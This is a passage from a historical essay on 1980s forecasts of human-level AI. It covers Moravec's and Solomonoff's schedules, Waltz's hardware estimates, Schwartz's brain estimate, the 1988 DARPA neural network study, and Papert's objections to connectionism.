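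Such a forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the brain estimate. Going from 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations takes between six and seven doublings, which shifts the dates by only about 13 years. McCarthy read the manuscript for Harvard University Press and recommended publishing it. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He was more critical of the ideas for building extremely small computers, and wanted the book to be franker about its wishful thinking.

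Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Later writers have disagreed about whether he meant that the hardware or the intelligence would reach human equivalence by then. The book's opening line, as Kirkus Reviews quoted it, is about complete robots and points to 2038: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years."

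This was at least Moravec's third schedule. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) had been far more optimistic, and he revised his schedule again ten years after *Mind Children*.

| When he wrote | Machine | Time to humanlike performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | millions of linked microprocessors, for billions of dollars | 10 years |
| around 1980 | supercomputer costing several million dollars | 20 years |
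| 1988 | personal computer | 40 years |
| 1998 | $1,000 computer | 40 years |

The early dates assumed that a government would pay for a crash programme on the scale of Apollo or the nuclear weapons laboratories. When none did, Moravec based his dates on when machines would become cheap enough. In the 1998 essay he explained that no one would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do the work of one person, so machines with humanlike performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In his later recollections, he gave the price in the 1988 forecast as $10,000. At the rate of improvement he assumed, the difference between the two prices amounts to less than seven years.

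### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected hardware to become cheap enough eventually and thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving. By "problem solving" he meant any mental work, including the kind people call creative or insightful. The theory would have to cover how a machine learns from data and from its own attempts, devises and tests new concepts, and stores information in a useful form, as well as how to implement all this on a computer.

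He had already supplied part of such a theory. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical account of prediction, which Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, describes him as championing through decades when probability was unpopular in AI. It assigns a sequence of symbols x the probability

P(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the computer programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. Short programs count for much more than long ones, since each extra bit halves a program's contribution. A thousand alternating 0s and 1s have a high probability because a short program can print them, while a thousand coin tosses usually need a program that lists them all. To predict the next symbol, one compares the probabilities of the possible continuations.

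Solomonoff's essay set out seven milestones, from A to G. Milestone A was the Dartmouth meeting, and the others were still in the future. He mostly gave the time between milestones instead of calendar years, so published summaries of his dates differ. For example, AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives ten or fifteen years from the general theory to a machine with near-human ability. Solomonoff himself gave five or ten years and then "only a few years more". The dates in the table start from 1985 and use three years for "a few".

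| Milestone | His interval | Full range | More likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 | 1986–2035 | 1987–2010 |
| C: machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 or 10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| D: computer that can read and use almost any English text | 5 or 10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| E: near-human problem solving in several fields | a few years after C and D | 1994–2048 | 1995–2023 |
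| F: capacity of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E | 2004–2058 | 2005–2033 |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F | 2015–2069 | 2016–2044 |

The later dates in each range are less firm than they look, because Solomonoff wrote that C and D might take "as little as" five or ten years. Milestone E is somewhat narrower than human-level AI, because he expected such a machine to work in the areas its builders had designed it for, probably mathematics, science and industry.

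Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first step. Solomonoff thought too few people were working on general theory, and complained that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away from it. The promising work he listed included Lenat's discovery programs, research by Herbert Simon and others on how scientists find laws, and Minsky's idea of the mind as a large number of small problem solvers. He did not mention neural networks, but he published the essay in June 1985, three months before Rumelhart's group circulated its report on backpropagation, so the omission is little evidence of what he would have thought of the method.

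In some respects he was closer to the connectionists than to Feigenbaum. He doubted that Japan's Fifth Generation project could reach general intelligence by putting many expert systems into one fast computer. He argued that expert systems imitate conscious thought, but that the unconscious mind does much of the more interesting work and may operate quite differently. He also thought it would be too laborious for people to program how the meaning of an English word changes with context, and he considered learning essential. A machine would start with simple sentences and move on to harder ones, as a child does.

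### Growth after human level

Solomonoff expected progress to accelerate after Milestone E, because the machines could do computer science and help make computers cheaper. He first estimated that a machine with the computing power of a brain might cost $10 million in 1985, and he assumed that the price would halve every four years. After 40 years, or ten halvings, one machine would cost about $10,000, and ten thousand of them would cost $100 million. He took ten thousand to be roughly the size of the computer science community. This calculation puts the hardware for Milestone F in 2025.

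He then described growth from that point with two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the original human community as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. In the first equation, the community grows in proportion to both R and x. In the second, x grows at a percentage rate proportional to c, with A as the constant of proportionality. With c fixed at 1, x has to double every four years, so A = ln 2 / 4 = 0.1733.

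Since the second equation means that dx/dt = A c x, dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = A c / R. Integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1) / 2R. Putting this back into the first equation leaves a single equation for the community:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1) / 2

The right-hand side grows with c², rather than with c as in ordinary exponential growth, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and c becomes infinite after a finite time. Duplicating the whole community would cost $100 million at the starting price, so spending $10 million a year makes R 0.1, and c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much reduces this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much extends it to 21.5.

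The growth is slow at first. Solving the equation for R = 0.1 shows that the community takes about 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It then takes only one more year to reach a hundred times its original size.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that his equations depended on new technologies continuing to appear. He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years. This is Milestone G, which would come in about 2036. To illustrate this growth, he asked readers to imagine a century of discoveries, from relativity to large digital computers, arriving in a single year.

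The equations also assume that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Lenat and Feigenbaum's objection about cancer research applies here too, since designing a chip, building a factory to make it and testing it must happen in sequence. In his afterthoughts, however, Solomonoff suspected that a single large machine would be more productive than the equivalent number of separate scientists, because its parts could share everything they knew, and that this would offset a three- to tenfold underestimate in his hardware cost.

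Solomonoff thought $10 million would buy a brain's worth of computing in 1985, while Moravec expected that price about two decades later. But Solomonoff expected prices to halve every four years, and Moravec expected them to halve every two. By 2030 the same computing power would cost about $4,100 by Solomonoff's estimate and $1,000 by Moravec's. The similarity of these figures is partly a coincidence and should not count as independent confirmation of either forecast.

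### Drexler and Kurzweil

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for proposing machines that assemble products atom by atom, gave no year for human-level AI in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that such machines would let researchers study the brain's neurons in detail and build electronic counterparts that worked about a million times as fast. Researchers might then copy the brain without first understanding thought. Like the connectionists, he was interested in the brain as a model, but he proposed copying its structure instead of training a network on examples. He cited Lenat's Eurisko as his example of what AI could already do.

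Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind, predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. To pass, a machine has to be mistaken for a person in typed conversation. He treated neural networks as one useful method among several, especially for recognising patterns. By 2005 he had narrowed his forecast to 2029. AI Impacts notes that he based it mostly on extrapolating hardware trends, together with a belief that the understanding needed for the software was growing exponentially.

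### Would the software follow?

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program to do anything intelligent. Moravec argued that programs would keep pace with hardware because AI had improved whenever researchers got faster machines. The computers available to AI laboratories had stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, and he blamed this for much of the field's disappointing progress. After 1990 their speed rose, reaching about 100 million instructions a second by the mid-1990s, and robots began to drive long distances on roads.

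Moravec's best example was the reading of printed text. By his account, programs that could read most printed letters appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 million instructions a second. These programs used feature detectors that programmers had built by hand. At 100 million instructions a second, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned entire character sets. If he is right, faster hardware also changes which methods work best, because it makes learning practical. NETtalk and the early digit networks, which each took days to train, fit this pattern well. But he wrote this in 1998, so it is not evidence that he foresaw the advantage of learning ten years earlier.

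The examples also come from tasks that were clearly held back by a shortage of computing power. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress in a field limited by knowledge need not follow computing power. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He thus conceded part of the objection. The cost trend can be used to estimate when a machine will be able to perform that many operations, but not when it will have the knowledge, which Lenat was trying to supply by hand.

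Home robots were an early test of Moravec's forecasts, and in 1998 he called them the one big exception to the success of his near-term predictions. He had hoped that the simple cleaning and transport robots of 1988 would lead to machines that perceived their surroundings and roamed freely, but the first models did not attract customers and the companies failed. The failure was commercial as much as technical, so it does not refute his view of software, though it shows that affordable computing power was not enough to bring a product to market on time.

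Other forecasters expected a delay between suitable hardware and human-level AI. Waltz, for instance, expected the hardware in 2017 and thought that human-level AI might take another twenty years. By 1998 Moravec also expected a delay. He thought hardware would be cheap enough in the 2020s but that humanlike competence was about forty years away, after robots had passed through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey.

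Solomonoff estimated the delay explicitly, giving the theory a separate range of 1 to 50 years. By comparison, an error in the brain estimate would shift Moravec's dates by only about 13 years. A forecast based only on hardware therefore looks more precise than it is, because it omits the largest source of uncertainty.

Solomonoff assumed that a machine would follow within a couple of decades of the theory, but his own work was a counterexample. Algorithmic probability, which was 25 years old in 1985, defines an ideal way to predict any sequence. No computer can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure can determine what every possible program will eventually print. Solomonoff (1985), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, said it promised near-optimum search procedures for two very broad classes of problems, but nobody had turned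 it into a general problem solver. Backpropagation, by contrast, was a practical method that still lacked a theory.

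## Forecasts that relied on connectionism

*Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted its Winter 1988 issue to artificial intelligence, and several contributors compared connectionism with the older methods. David Waltz made the most detailed forecast. He believed that people could build truly intelligent machines, "perhaps within our lifetimes", but that they would need an adequate science of cognition, an enormous program with senses and limbs attached, and far more powerful hardware. He expected the hardware to be the easiest problem, and it is the only one for which he gave a timeline.

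### Why Waltz gave up on heuristic search

As a graduate student in the late 1960s, Waltz had learned that the nature of a problem determines what an efficient solution looks like, so any system that solved the problem well, whether a person or a computer, would come to work in a similar way. Researchers could therefore study thought by writing efficient programs. Twenty years later he believed that the available computers had limited which methods researchers considered. An ordinary computer performs one step at a time, which suits a search that tries one branch after another. Psychologists had also encouraged the idea of search, because people who thought aloud while solving puzzles seemed to proceed by trial and error.

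Waltz's main objection was about scale. A typical search program received its problem from a user, chose among a few possible actions and had no deadline. Someone crossing a busy street has to decide what to pay attention to, can move in countless ways and has about a second to choose. Waltz could not see how a search program would find suitable goals and actions in such conditions, though he had no proof that it was impossible. DENDRAL had shown that the right knowledge can cut 43 million candidates to one, but its designers knew in advance that every problem would be about the structure of a molecule.

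Waltz also thought most AI programs represented the world too coarsely, because their symbols corresponded roughly to words. He compared conversation to charades, in which the speaker gives a few clues and the listener works out the meaning from the memories they call up. If he was right, a program that stores facts in wordlike symbols has mostly clues and lacks the memories needed to interpret them.

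### Looking up answers

Waltz suspected that people usually solve problems by remembering similar ones. He and Craig Stanfill had built programs that worked this way on his company's computer, the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 small processors. In a medical version, each processor holds a record of one past patient's symptoms and diagnosis. The program sends a new patient's symptoms to all the processors at once. Each processor scores how closely its record matches, and the program proposes the diagnosis from the closest records.

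The hard part is deciding what counts as close. Two patients may share a cough, which is common and does little to narrow the diagnosis, or a rare rash that nearly always indicates the same disease. The program therefore uses all the records to calculate how common each symptom is and how strongly it is associated with each diagnosis, and weights the matches accordingly.

Waltz and Stanfill called this memory-based reasoning. Unlike a neural network, it has no hidden units and needs no long training, since one teaches it by adding records. Waltz grouped both methods as associative memories because they generalise from examples and keep working when parts fail. He also said that his own system ignored patients' medical histories and could not work out that the dose of a drug should depend on the patient's weight, which a programmer can state in one rule.

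These faults help explain why Waltz expected hybrids to be the most promising near-term applications. An associative memory would quickly propose a conclusion, and a conventional program would check whether the differences between the new case and the remembered ones mattered. If the closest match to a pregnant patient was a man, for instance, the conventional program could reject the treatment he had received. Hybrids would avoid most of the search because the conventional program would have only a few proposals to check. Waltz thought the memory would use most of the computing power.

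### Teaching a machine

Waltz based his case for learning partly on the experience of Frederick Brooks, who had worked on a very large operating system at IBM and found that adding programmers does not speed up a software project. Waltz put the best team size at about five people. A program with human-level intelligence would be far larger than any yet written, so he concluded that writing it all by hand would be too slow and unreliable, and that the machine would have to learn much of its structure from experience.

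This argument also counts against the plan behind Cyc, although Waltz did not mention that project. It applies less strongly to Cyc because people can enter separate facts without waiting for one another, whereas programmers often have to wait. But Cyc's frames referred to one another, so its staff could not work entirely independently.

Parallel hardware gave Waltz another reason to favour learning. Writing a different program for each of tens of thousands of processors was impractical. The processors could either all run the same program on different data, as they did in his own system, or learn different things.

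Waltz did not think one large network could learn everything. Networks like NETtalk needed tens of thousands of trials to learn moderately complex behaviour, and they received a correction after each attempt. He called learning from such immediate feedback the static credit assignment problem and considered it fairly tractable. In the temporal version, the reward or punishment comes long after the actions that caused it. For example, a robot whose battery runs flat far from its charger has to work out which of the past hour's decisions was the mistake. Waltz thought researchers had made promising progress on this problem but had not solved it.

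Waltz also doubted that a large network with random connections could organise itself into a mind. Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues had found that two-month-old infants, who are too young to have learned about objects by touch, show surprise when an object disappears or seems to pass through another. Foals can walk and avoid obstacles within minutes of birth. Waltz concluded that the known learning methods would produce only modules of an intelligent system, and that designers would have to supply its basic sensory organisation.

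The evidence from animals is a good reason to think built-in structure helps, but it doesn't show how much a machine would need. Unlike a foal, which has to walk on its first day to survive, a machine can train for years before anyone relies on it.

Waltz based the overall design on Minsky's idea of a "society of mind", in which very many simple agents each respond to one kind of event. In Waltz's version, a child first forms separate agents for being burned, cut and pinched. Because all three events hurt, the child then forms a more general agent for pain, and after many such steps has agents for abstract ideas such as causation. Logical reasoning would therefore develop late in learning, whereas McCarthy wanted to start with it. Waltz admitted that this description was still too imprecise to design a program from.

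### Schwartz's estimate of the brain

To estimate how powerful the hardware had to be, Waltz used figures from another essay in the issue, *The New Connectionism*, by Jacob Schwartz of New York University. Schwartz assumed 100 billion neurons, each receiving signals through about 10,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons. About 100 times a second, a neuron combines 10,000 bytes of input with 40,000 bytes describing the state of its synapses. Schwartz took this to require roughly 10 million arithmetic operations a second, so the whole brain would need

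100 billion neurons × 10 million operations = 10¹⁸ operations a second

This is 100,000 times Moravec's figure of 10¹³, largely because Schwartz estimated the computation needed to imitate every neuron. He wrote that a rate many orders of magnitude lower might be enough if researchers could discover the logical content of the brain's activity. By his neuron-level estimate, even the largest supercomputers of the next decade would reach only about a millionth of the brain's speed.

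Schwartz allowed one byte of memory for the long-term strength of each synapse and four more for its short-term state. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the long-term strengths would take 10¹⁵ bytes, but Schwartz gave 10¹⁶. Waltz derived a total of 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes from Schwartz's estimates. The discrepancy is smaller than the uncertainty, since Schwartz warned that his figures could be wrong by a factor of about 100.

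### How Waltz reached 2012 and 2017

A Connection Machine cost about $4 million and could process about 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second. Waltz estimated that this was 20 million times too slow. He considered $20 million affordable, because the most expensive supercomputers already cost that much. That would buy five Connection Machines, reducing the shortfall to a factor of four million. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, aimed to make computers a thousand times more powerful within ten years. Waltz assumed that this rate would continue.

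The shortfall in memory was smaller, but Waltz expected it to take longer to close. Two gigabytes cost about $1 million, so 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes would have cost $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt. But the price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. Six more such falls would bring the cost down to $20 million.

| | Processing speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to match the brain | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ bits a second | 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes |
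| Available for $20 million | 1.8 × 10¹³ bits a second | 4 × 10¹⁰ bytes |
| Shortfall | 4 million times | 1 million times |
| Expected improvement | 1,000 times in 10 years | 10 times in 5 years |
| Time needed | 22 years | 30 years |
| Waltz's date | 2012 | 2017 |

Waltz allowed about 25 years for processing speed and named 2012, though counting 22 years from 1988 gives 2010. He expected memory to take longer, so he named 2017 for the complete machine. In a footnote, he said that disks could hold the same amount at an affordable price well before then.

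The memory forecast extended a trend that had lasted 35 years. The speed forecast depended on a government programme meeting its goal and progress then continuing at the same rate for another decade. A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling every year, twice as often as Moravec assumed. At Moravec's rate, closing the gap would take 44 years, until 2032.

Waltz argued that parallel machines would allow faster progress. Doubling the speed of a single processor usually more than doubles its cost, but doubling the number of processors in a parallel machine can double its power for about twice the money or less. He expected mass production to make these processors cheaper as fast as memory chips. But the price of memory was falling a hundredfold every ten years, not a thousandfold. At that rate, it would take 33 years, until 2021, to reach the needed speed, which would be later than the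 needed memory.

Even so, changing the rate of improvement moves the date by only a decade or two, while the choice of what to measure in the brain can matter much more. Schwartz also estimated that the brain's neurons together send out signals at about 10¹³ bits a second, a rate that five Connection Machines could exceed in 1988. This rate is a poor measure of the brain's work because it counts each signal once, although the signal may reach thousands of synapses. But the comparison shows that a computer's speed in bits a second is a poor guide to whether it matches a brain.

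### Waltz's expectations for the software

Waltz thought that human-level AI would probably take until well after 2017, because researchers still had to understand the mind, gather the necessary knowledge and engineer the software. Even a machine with the right hardware and initial structure might need twenty years to reach an adult's competence, as a person does. He expected researchers to need more than one such experiment. If the first began in 2017 and a second followed it, they would end in 2037 and 2057. Waltz did not calculate these years or give a final date.

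The figure of twenty years is based on the machine learning at about a child's pace, which is plausible for a robot that has to try things in the physical world. Waltz expected machines to absorb encyclopedias and other books quite readily, but he believed that deep understanding also required perception and knowledge of the physical and social world. People would not have to repeat the upbringing for every machine, because they could copy a trained one onto identical hardware. Waltz wondered what kind of intelligence would result if one individual suddenly became many.

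Waltz thought such machines would seem alien. They might have perfect recall of vast amounts of information, but no recognisable emotions or drives unless people built them in. Something like frustration might help a machine decide when to give up on a task. He considered the prospect likely enough to justify policy planning in 1988, although he also wrote that extrapolating from current progress suggested a very long wait.

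His forecast depends on connectionism in a broad sense. He assumed that machines would learn from examples on parallel hardware, but not that they would use backpropagation. In an endnote he called backpropagation, the method at the centre of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes, one of the most successful ways of learning. But the essay's main examples came from his own memory-based system, and he expected both methods to be parts of something larger.

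### Doubts about copying the brain

Waltz took his estimate of the brain from Schwartz, who did not share his hopes for brainlike computers. Schwartz found the enthusiasm for "neural net machines" suspect, and wrote that nobody had yet made a serious argument for their supposedly vast potential. Apart from the senses, scientists knew essentially nothing about how the brain worked, so he considered any claim that a particular computer imitated it "pure conjecture". Modellers usually treated all neurons as identical, although neurons look very different from one another under a microscope.

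Schwartz also thought that brains and computers were good at different things. A neuron can have tens of thousands of connections, but growing nerve fibres find their targets only roughly. A computer chip has far fewer connections, but they are exact, and its parts can be closely synchronized. Engineers can therefore use procedures that give a useful result only if every step happens at the right moment. Evolution could hardly produce such a procedure, because it works by small changes that must each be useful on their own. Schwartz pointed out that the Connection Machine and other large parallel computers of the time were wired in highly artificial patterns.

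Schwartz made an exception for the work of Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology. Mead had built chips modelled on parts of the ear and eye. The chips processed sound and images as continuously varying voltages instead of digits. Schwartz admired them more as electronics than as neuroscience.

Schwartz's objections are strong against anyone who expected a computer to become intelligent because it resembled a brain, but weaker against networks that people judge by their results. Rumelhart and colleagues had already said that backpropagation was not a plausible account of learning in brains, and its use of exact arithmetic fits Schwartz's view that engineers should use what computers do well. Schwartz did not discuss backpropagation, and the learning theory he examined was Hebb's rule, a 1940s proposal that a connection strengthens when it repeatedly helps make the receiving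 neuron fire.

Jack Cowan, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, and David Sharp, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, surveyed the history of neural network models in *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence*. They began with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 proof that networks of simple threshold units, given unlimited memory, can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. If someone can describe exactly what a machine supposedly cannot do, some network can do it. The theorem removes one objection in principle to human-level AI in a network, but it gives no reason to prefer networks to ordinary computers, for which the same is true, and no method for finding the right network.

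Cowan and Sharp also explained how a network of unreliable units can work reliably. John von Neumann had proposed representing each bit of information by many neurons, with the majority deciding its value. Cowan and Shmuel Winograd later found a more efficient scheme, in which each bit is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps to represent many bits. This gave some mathematical support to the claim that networks tolerate faults, which Waltz listed among their attractions. Other ideas about the brain had failed in tests. For example, Pitts and McCulloch had suggested that the cortex scans the possible versions of a pattern about ten times a second, but experiments by McCulloch and Donald MacKay refuted this.

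Daniel Hillis, who had designed the Connection Machine, was interested in making intelligence emerge from simple rules that nobody had to plan in detail. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, he described a simulation in which hundreds of thousands of programs competed at sorting numbers. The simulation kept the better sorters and combined their instructions to produce offspring, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, it produced very efficient sorting programs. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and wrote that he would have had little idea how to fix the simulation if it had failed.

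Simulated evolution supports the connectionists' hope that people can produce a useful system without designing its details, although it is not a neural network method. Sorting suits simulated evolution unusually well, however, because a computer can check at once whether a list is in order. Nobody had a comparable test for intelligence that a computer could apply to hundreds of thousands of candidates.

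Hillis guessed that a system produced this way would not be intelligent at first but could become so once people had taught it, much as they teach a child. He admitted that this was "just a dream" and that hope motivated him more than the probability of success. Hillis and Waltz both worked on the Connection Machine and expected people to teach an intelligent machine, but only Waltz gave a schedule.

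### The DARPA study

DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks after *Perceptrons*, but in 1987 it decided to look at them again. About 2,000 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego that summer, and when DARPA asked for position papers, it received almost 300. Jasper Lupo, an official in the agency's Tactical Technology Office, then commissioned a national study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Bernard Widrow, co-inventor of the delta rule, directed the study.

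From October 1987 to February 1988, the study's panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. Many panel members were leading supporters of neural networks. Waltz sat on the panel that compared networks with other technologies, while Rumelhart and Hopfield helped to plan a research programme. The members therefore had an interest in a favourable verdict. Widrow nevertheless complained in his introduction that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field.

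The panels compared machines with nervous systems by how many connections they could store and how many they could process per second. For the human cortex, they used the common estimate of 10¹⁴ connections and assumed that each operated about 100 times a second, which gives about 10¹⁶ connections processed per second.

| System | Connections stored | Connections processed a second |
|---|---|---|
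| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| VAX minicomputer | 32 million | 100,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million |
| MX-1/16 (experimental, projected) | 50 million | 120 million |
| Human cortex | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |

They estimated that a fly's nervous system processes about a billion connections a second, roughly a hundred times as many as the simulators then available. They put worms, flies and bees on the same chart and remarked that researchers would be very pleased to match a fly or a bee. The chart compares only storage and speed, and a computer with as many connections as a bee would also need the right structure and weights to behave like a bee.

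By these figures, a single Connection Machine was about 770 million times slower than the cortex, whereas Waltz had estimated 20 million times. The panels' figure is larger even though their estimate of the brain's work was lower than Schwartz's. They measured how fast the machine could simulate a network, and Waltz used the total number of bits it could process. At his assumed rate of progress, the difference would delay a machine that matched the brain by about five years. The panels also reported that linking several of the existing massively parallel machines would add little speed or storage, while Waltz had assumed that one could simply plug five of them together.

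The panels projected that within five or six years, systems would have up to about 10¹⁰ connections and be able to process about 10¹² a second. Both figures were 10,000 times lower than those for the cortex, but the systems would have to be about 100,000 times faster than typical simulators. The panels expected much of the gain to come from special-purpose electronic chips and optical devices that were still in development. The hardware forecast was ambitious, but the study's general conclusions gave no date for human-level AI.

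### Applications in use

The panels reviewed 77 applications and found only four in regular use:

- a program from the company Nestor that judged the risk of loans
- a monitor that GTE was installing on a production line for fluorescent bulbs
- an Intel program that recognised 100 spoken words
- a device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines

The last of these was probably the greatest commercial success, and it consisted of a single artificial neuron. The production monitor had only one layer, and Nestor's program used a training method other than backpropagation. At least three of the four therefore owed little to the 1986 breakthrough.

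Networks trained by backpropagation had done well in demonstrations. One learned from 104 examples to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock, and correctly classified about 90% of another 104. The panels judged that it compared favourably with human operators and conventional programs. Another network learned to identify ten spoken vowels. Feynman had asked how well other techniques worked, and on this task the best conventional method had the same error rate.

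The study's panels nevertheless called neural networks an important new approach to computing because they could adapt and learn, and advised DARPA to re-examine them. But they thought networks were highly unlikely to replace symbolic AI, and expected them to find a niche beside it. They also declined to conclude that training would save labour, because too little was known about how training times would grow on large, real problems, and designing a good network might take as much work as writing a conventional program. Lupo was more enthusiastic, and personally thought neural networks would be "the next major advance in computing technology".

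### Money and press expectations

The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the study had recommended spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years, close to what Japan's Fifth Generation project eventually cost. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that DARPA was preparing a smaller first step, a two-year "seed grant" programme to explore the advantages of neural networks over conventional computers.

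*The Scientist* reported that industry was already putting millions of dollars into research and that courses were turning away graduate students. A late-1980s article, reprinted in *Popular Science*'s "From the archives", counted more than 100 companies working on neural networks, including IBM, AT&T and Fujitsu. It listed products that businesses might expect, such as systems that read handwriting and recognise faces, computer loan officers and bond traders, and controllers for factory robots. These were narrow tasks, similar to the ones companies had hoped to give expert systems a few years earlier.

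Some reports made the existing networks sound more capable than they were. In the magazine *Mosaic*, Finkbeiner (1988) wrote that they could play backgammon, recognise faces from parts of photographs, classify animals, learn irregular verbs, recognise aeroplanes and evaluate credit applicants. Researchers had built networks for such tasks, but the list did not separate demonstrations from working products. The DARPA panels found four applications in use, and only credit evaluation was also on Finkbeiner's list.

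## Objections to connectionism and the replies

*Artificial Intelligence*, the 1988 issue of *Daedalus* in which Waltz published his forecast, opens with an essay by Papert, one of the best-known critics of neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalled that when he helped plan the issue in late 1985, nobody at the meeting suggested that connectionism would soon dominate every discussion of AI. Critics of the revived movement asked whether networks would still work on large problems, combine ideas in an orderly way, and acquire common sense. None of the critics discussed here named a year for human-level AI, but each objection had consequences for forecasts that did.

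### Whether small results would scale

Papert's main example was the exclusive-or network of 1986, which took 558 sweeps through four cases, or 2,232 presentations, to learn its task. He asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. A supporter could choose the first answer and a sceptic the second, but Papert thought it more useful to ask why this task took so many presentations and which tasks would take more.

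Part of Papert's answer was that exclusive-or combines two easier tasks. The output has to come on when only the first input is on, and when only the second is. A single unit can do either task. With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, it comes on in the first case and stays off for the other three combinations of inputs. But a network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training it on one task can disturb what it has learned about the other. Papert called this the cost of holism. The effect was mild for exclusive-or, but he and Minsky had proved in the 1960s that combining tasks can make them harder for a perceptron by an arbitrarily large factor.

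He did not claim that such interference was inevitable. Radio stations broadcast through the same space at the same time, and a receiver can still separate them. But he wanted proof that a particular kind of network could do something similar, which he thought connectionists were merely assuming.

In a chapter added to a new edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert suggested that recent connectionist theories might be "built on quicksand". The theories rested on toy-sized problems, and nobody had shown by analysis that networks would perform as well on problems of realistic size. Minsky and Papert expected the networks to scale as badly as brute-force search programs.

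The symmetry network in the *Nature* paper illustrates the danger. Its weights for the three mirror pairs of inputs were in the ratio 1:2:4. A row of 40 inputs has 20 such pairs. If the ratios continued, the largest weight would have to be 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times the smallest, and training would have to set it accurately enough for the sums to cancel. A designer could avoid this by giving each group of up to three pairs its own two hidden units. Fourteen hidden units would then be enough, with weights still in the ratio 1:2:4. In 1988, however, the only way to learn whether backpropagation would find such a solution was to try.

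Rumelhart and McClelland had already answered the original edition of *Perceptrons*, calling its analysis of one-layer networks exactly correct but saying that the theorems did not apply to systems "even a little more complex". This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the book had ruled out all neural networks. It did not answer the new chapter, because a lack of proof that large networks must fail is no evidence that they will succeed.

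The better reply came from experiments. NETtalk improved as it gained hidden units, and Le Cun's group found in 1989 that training on real postcodes scaled far better than small artificial problems had suggested. Much larger networks later did things that small ones could not, so Minsky and Papert's expectation was wrong in practice. But they were right that nobody in 1988 had a theory to justify confidence.

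Papert also denied that faster computers explained the revival. The influential demonstrations all ran on small machines, he wrote, and "could have been done in 1970 with ease." This is plausible for exclusive-or, but less so for the past-tense model, which needed 260 hours of training, or for NETtalk, which needed days. Papert preferred a cultural explanation, in which connectionism benefited from public fascination with supercomputers, the prestige of biology, and a turn towards holistic thinking. These trends may explain why so many people became interested, but they have no bearing on whether the methods work.

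Papert was cautious, but he did not dislike bold ideas. He compared early AI with the Wright brothers' first flight, and had little respect for critics who complained that a short hop on a beach did not prove that air travel was practical. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) had likewise said that the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims for early thinking machines were, on balance, more wrong than the enthusiasts. In 1988 Papert wrote that progress in AI is harder to recognise because people call a little intelligence stupidity, even though they accept a short flight as a flight. He thought AI was still at this stage, so it was hard to tell which of a machine's feeble performances were steps towards intelligence.

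This meant that nobody could use the demonstrations of 1986 and 1987 to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but it did not show that the date was distant. Minsky's own experience was a warning to forecasters. He had once predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation", and he later told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

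### Whether one mechanism is enough

Papert's second objection applied to symbolic AI as much as to connectionism. Newell believed that if-then rules could express all knowledge, while the *Parallel Distributed Processing* group expected networks of simple units to provide an equally universal mechanism. Papert thought both made a category error. Discovering how life began would not explain why tigers have stripes. Similarly, a mechanism present in all thinking might explain very little about any particular kind of thinking. He wanted AI to explain how playing chess differs from falling in love, as well as what the two have in common.

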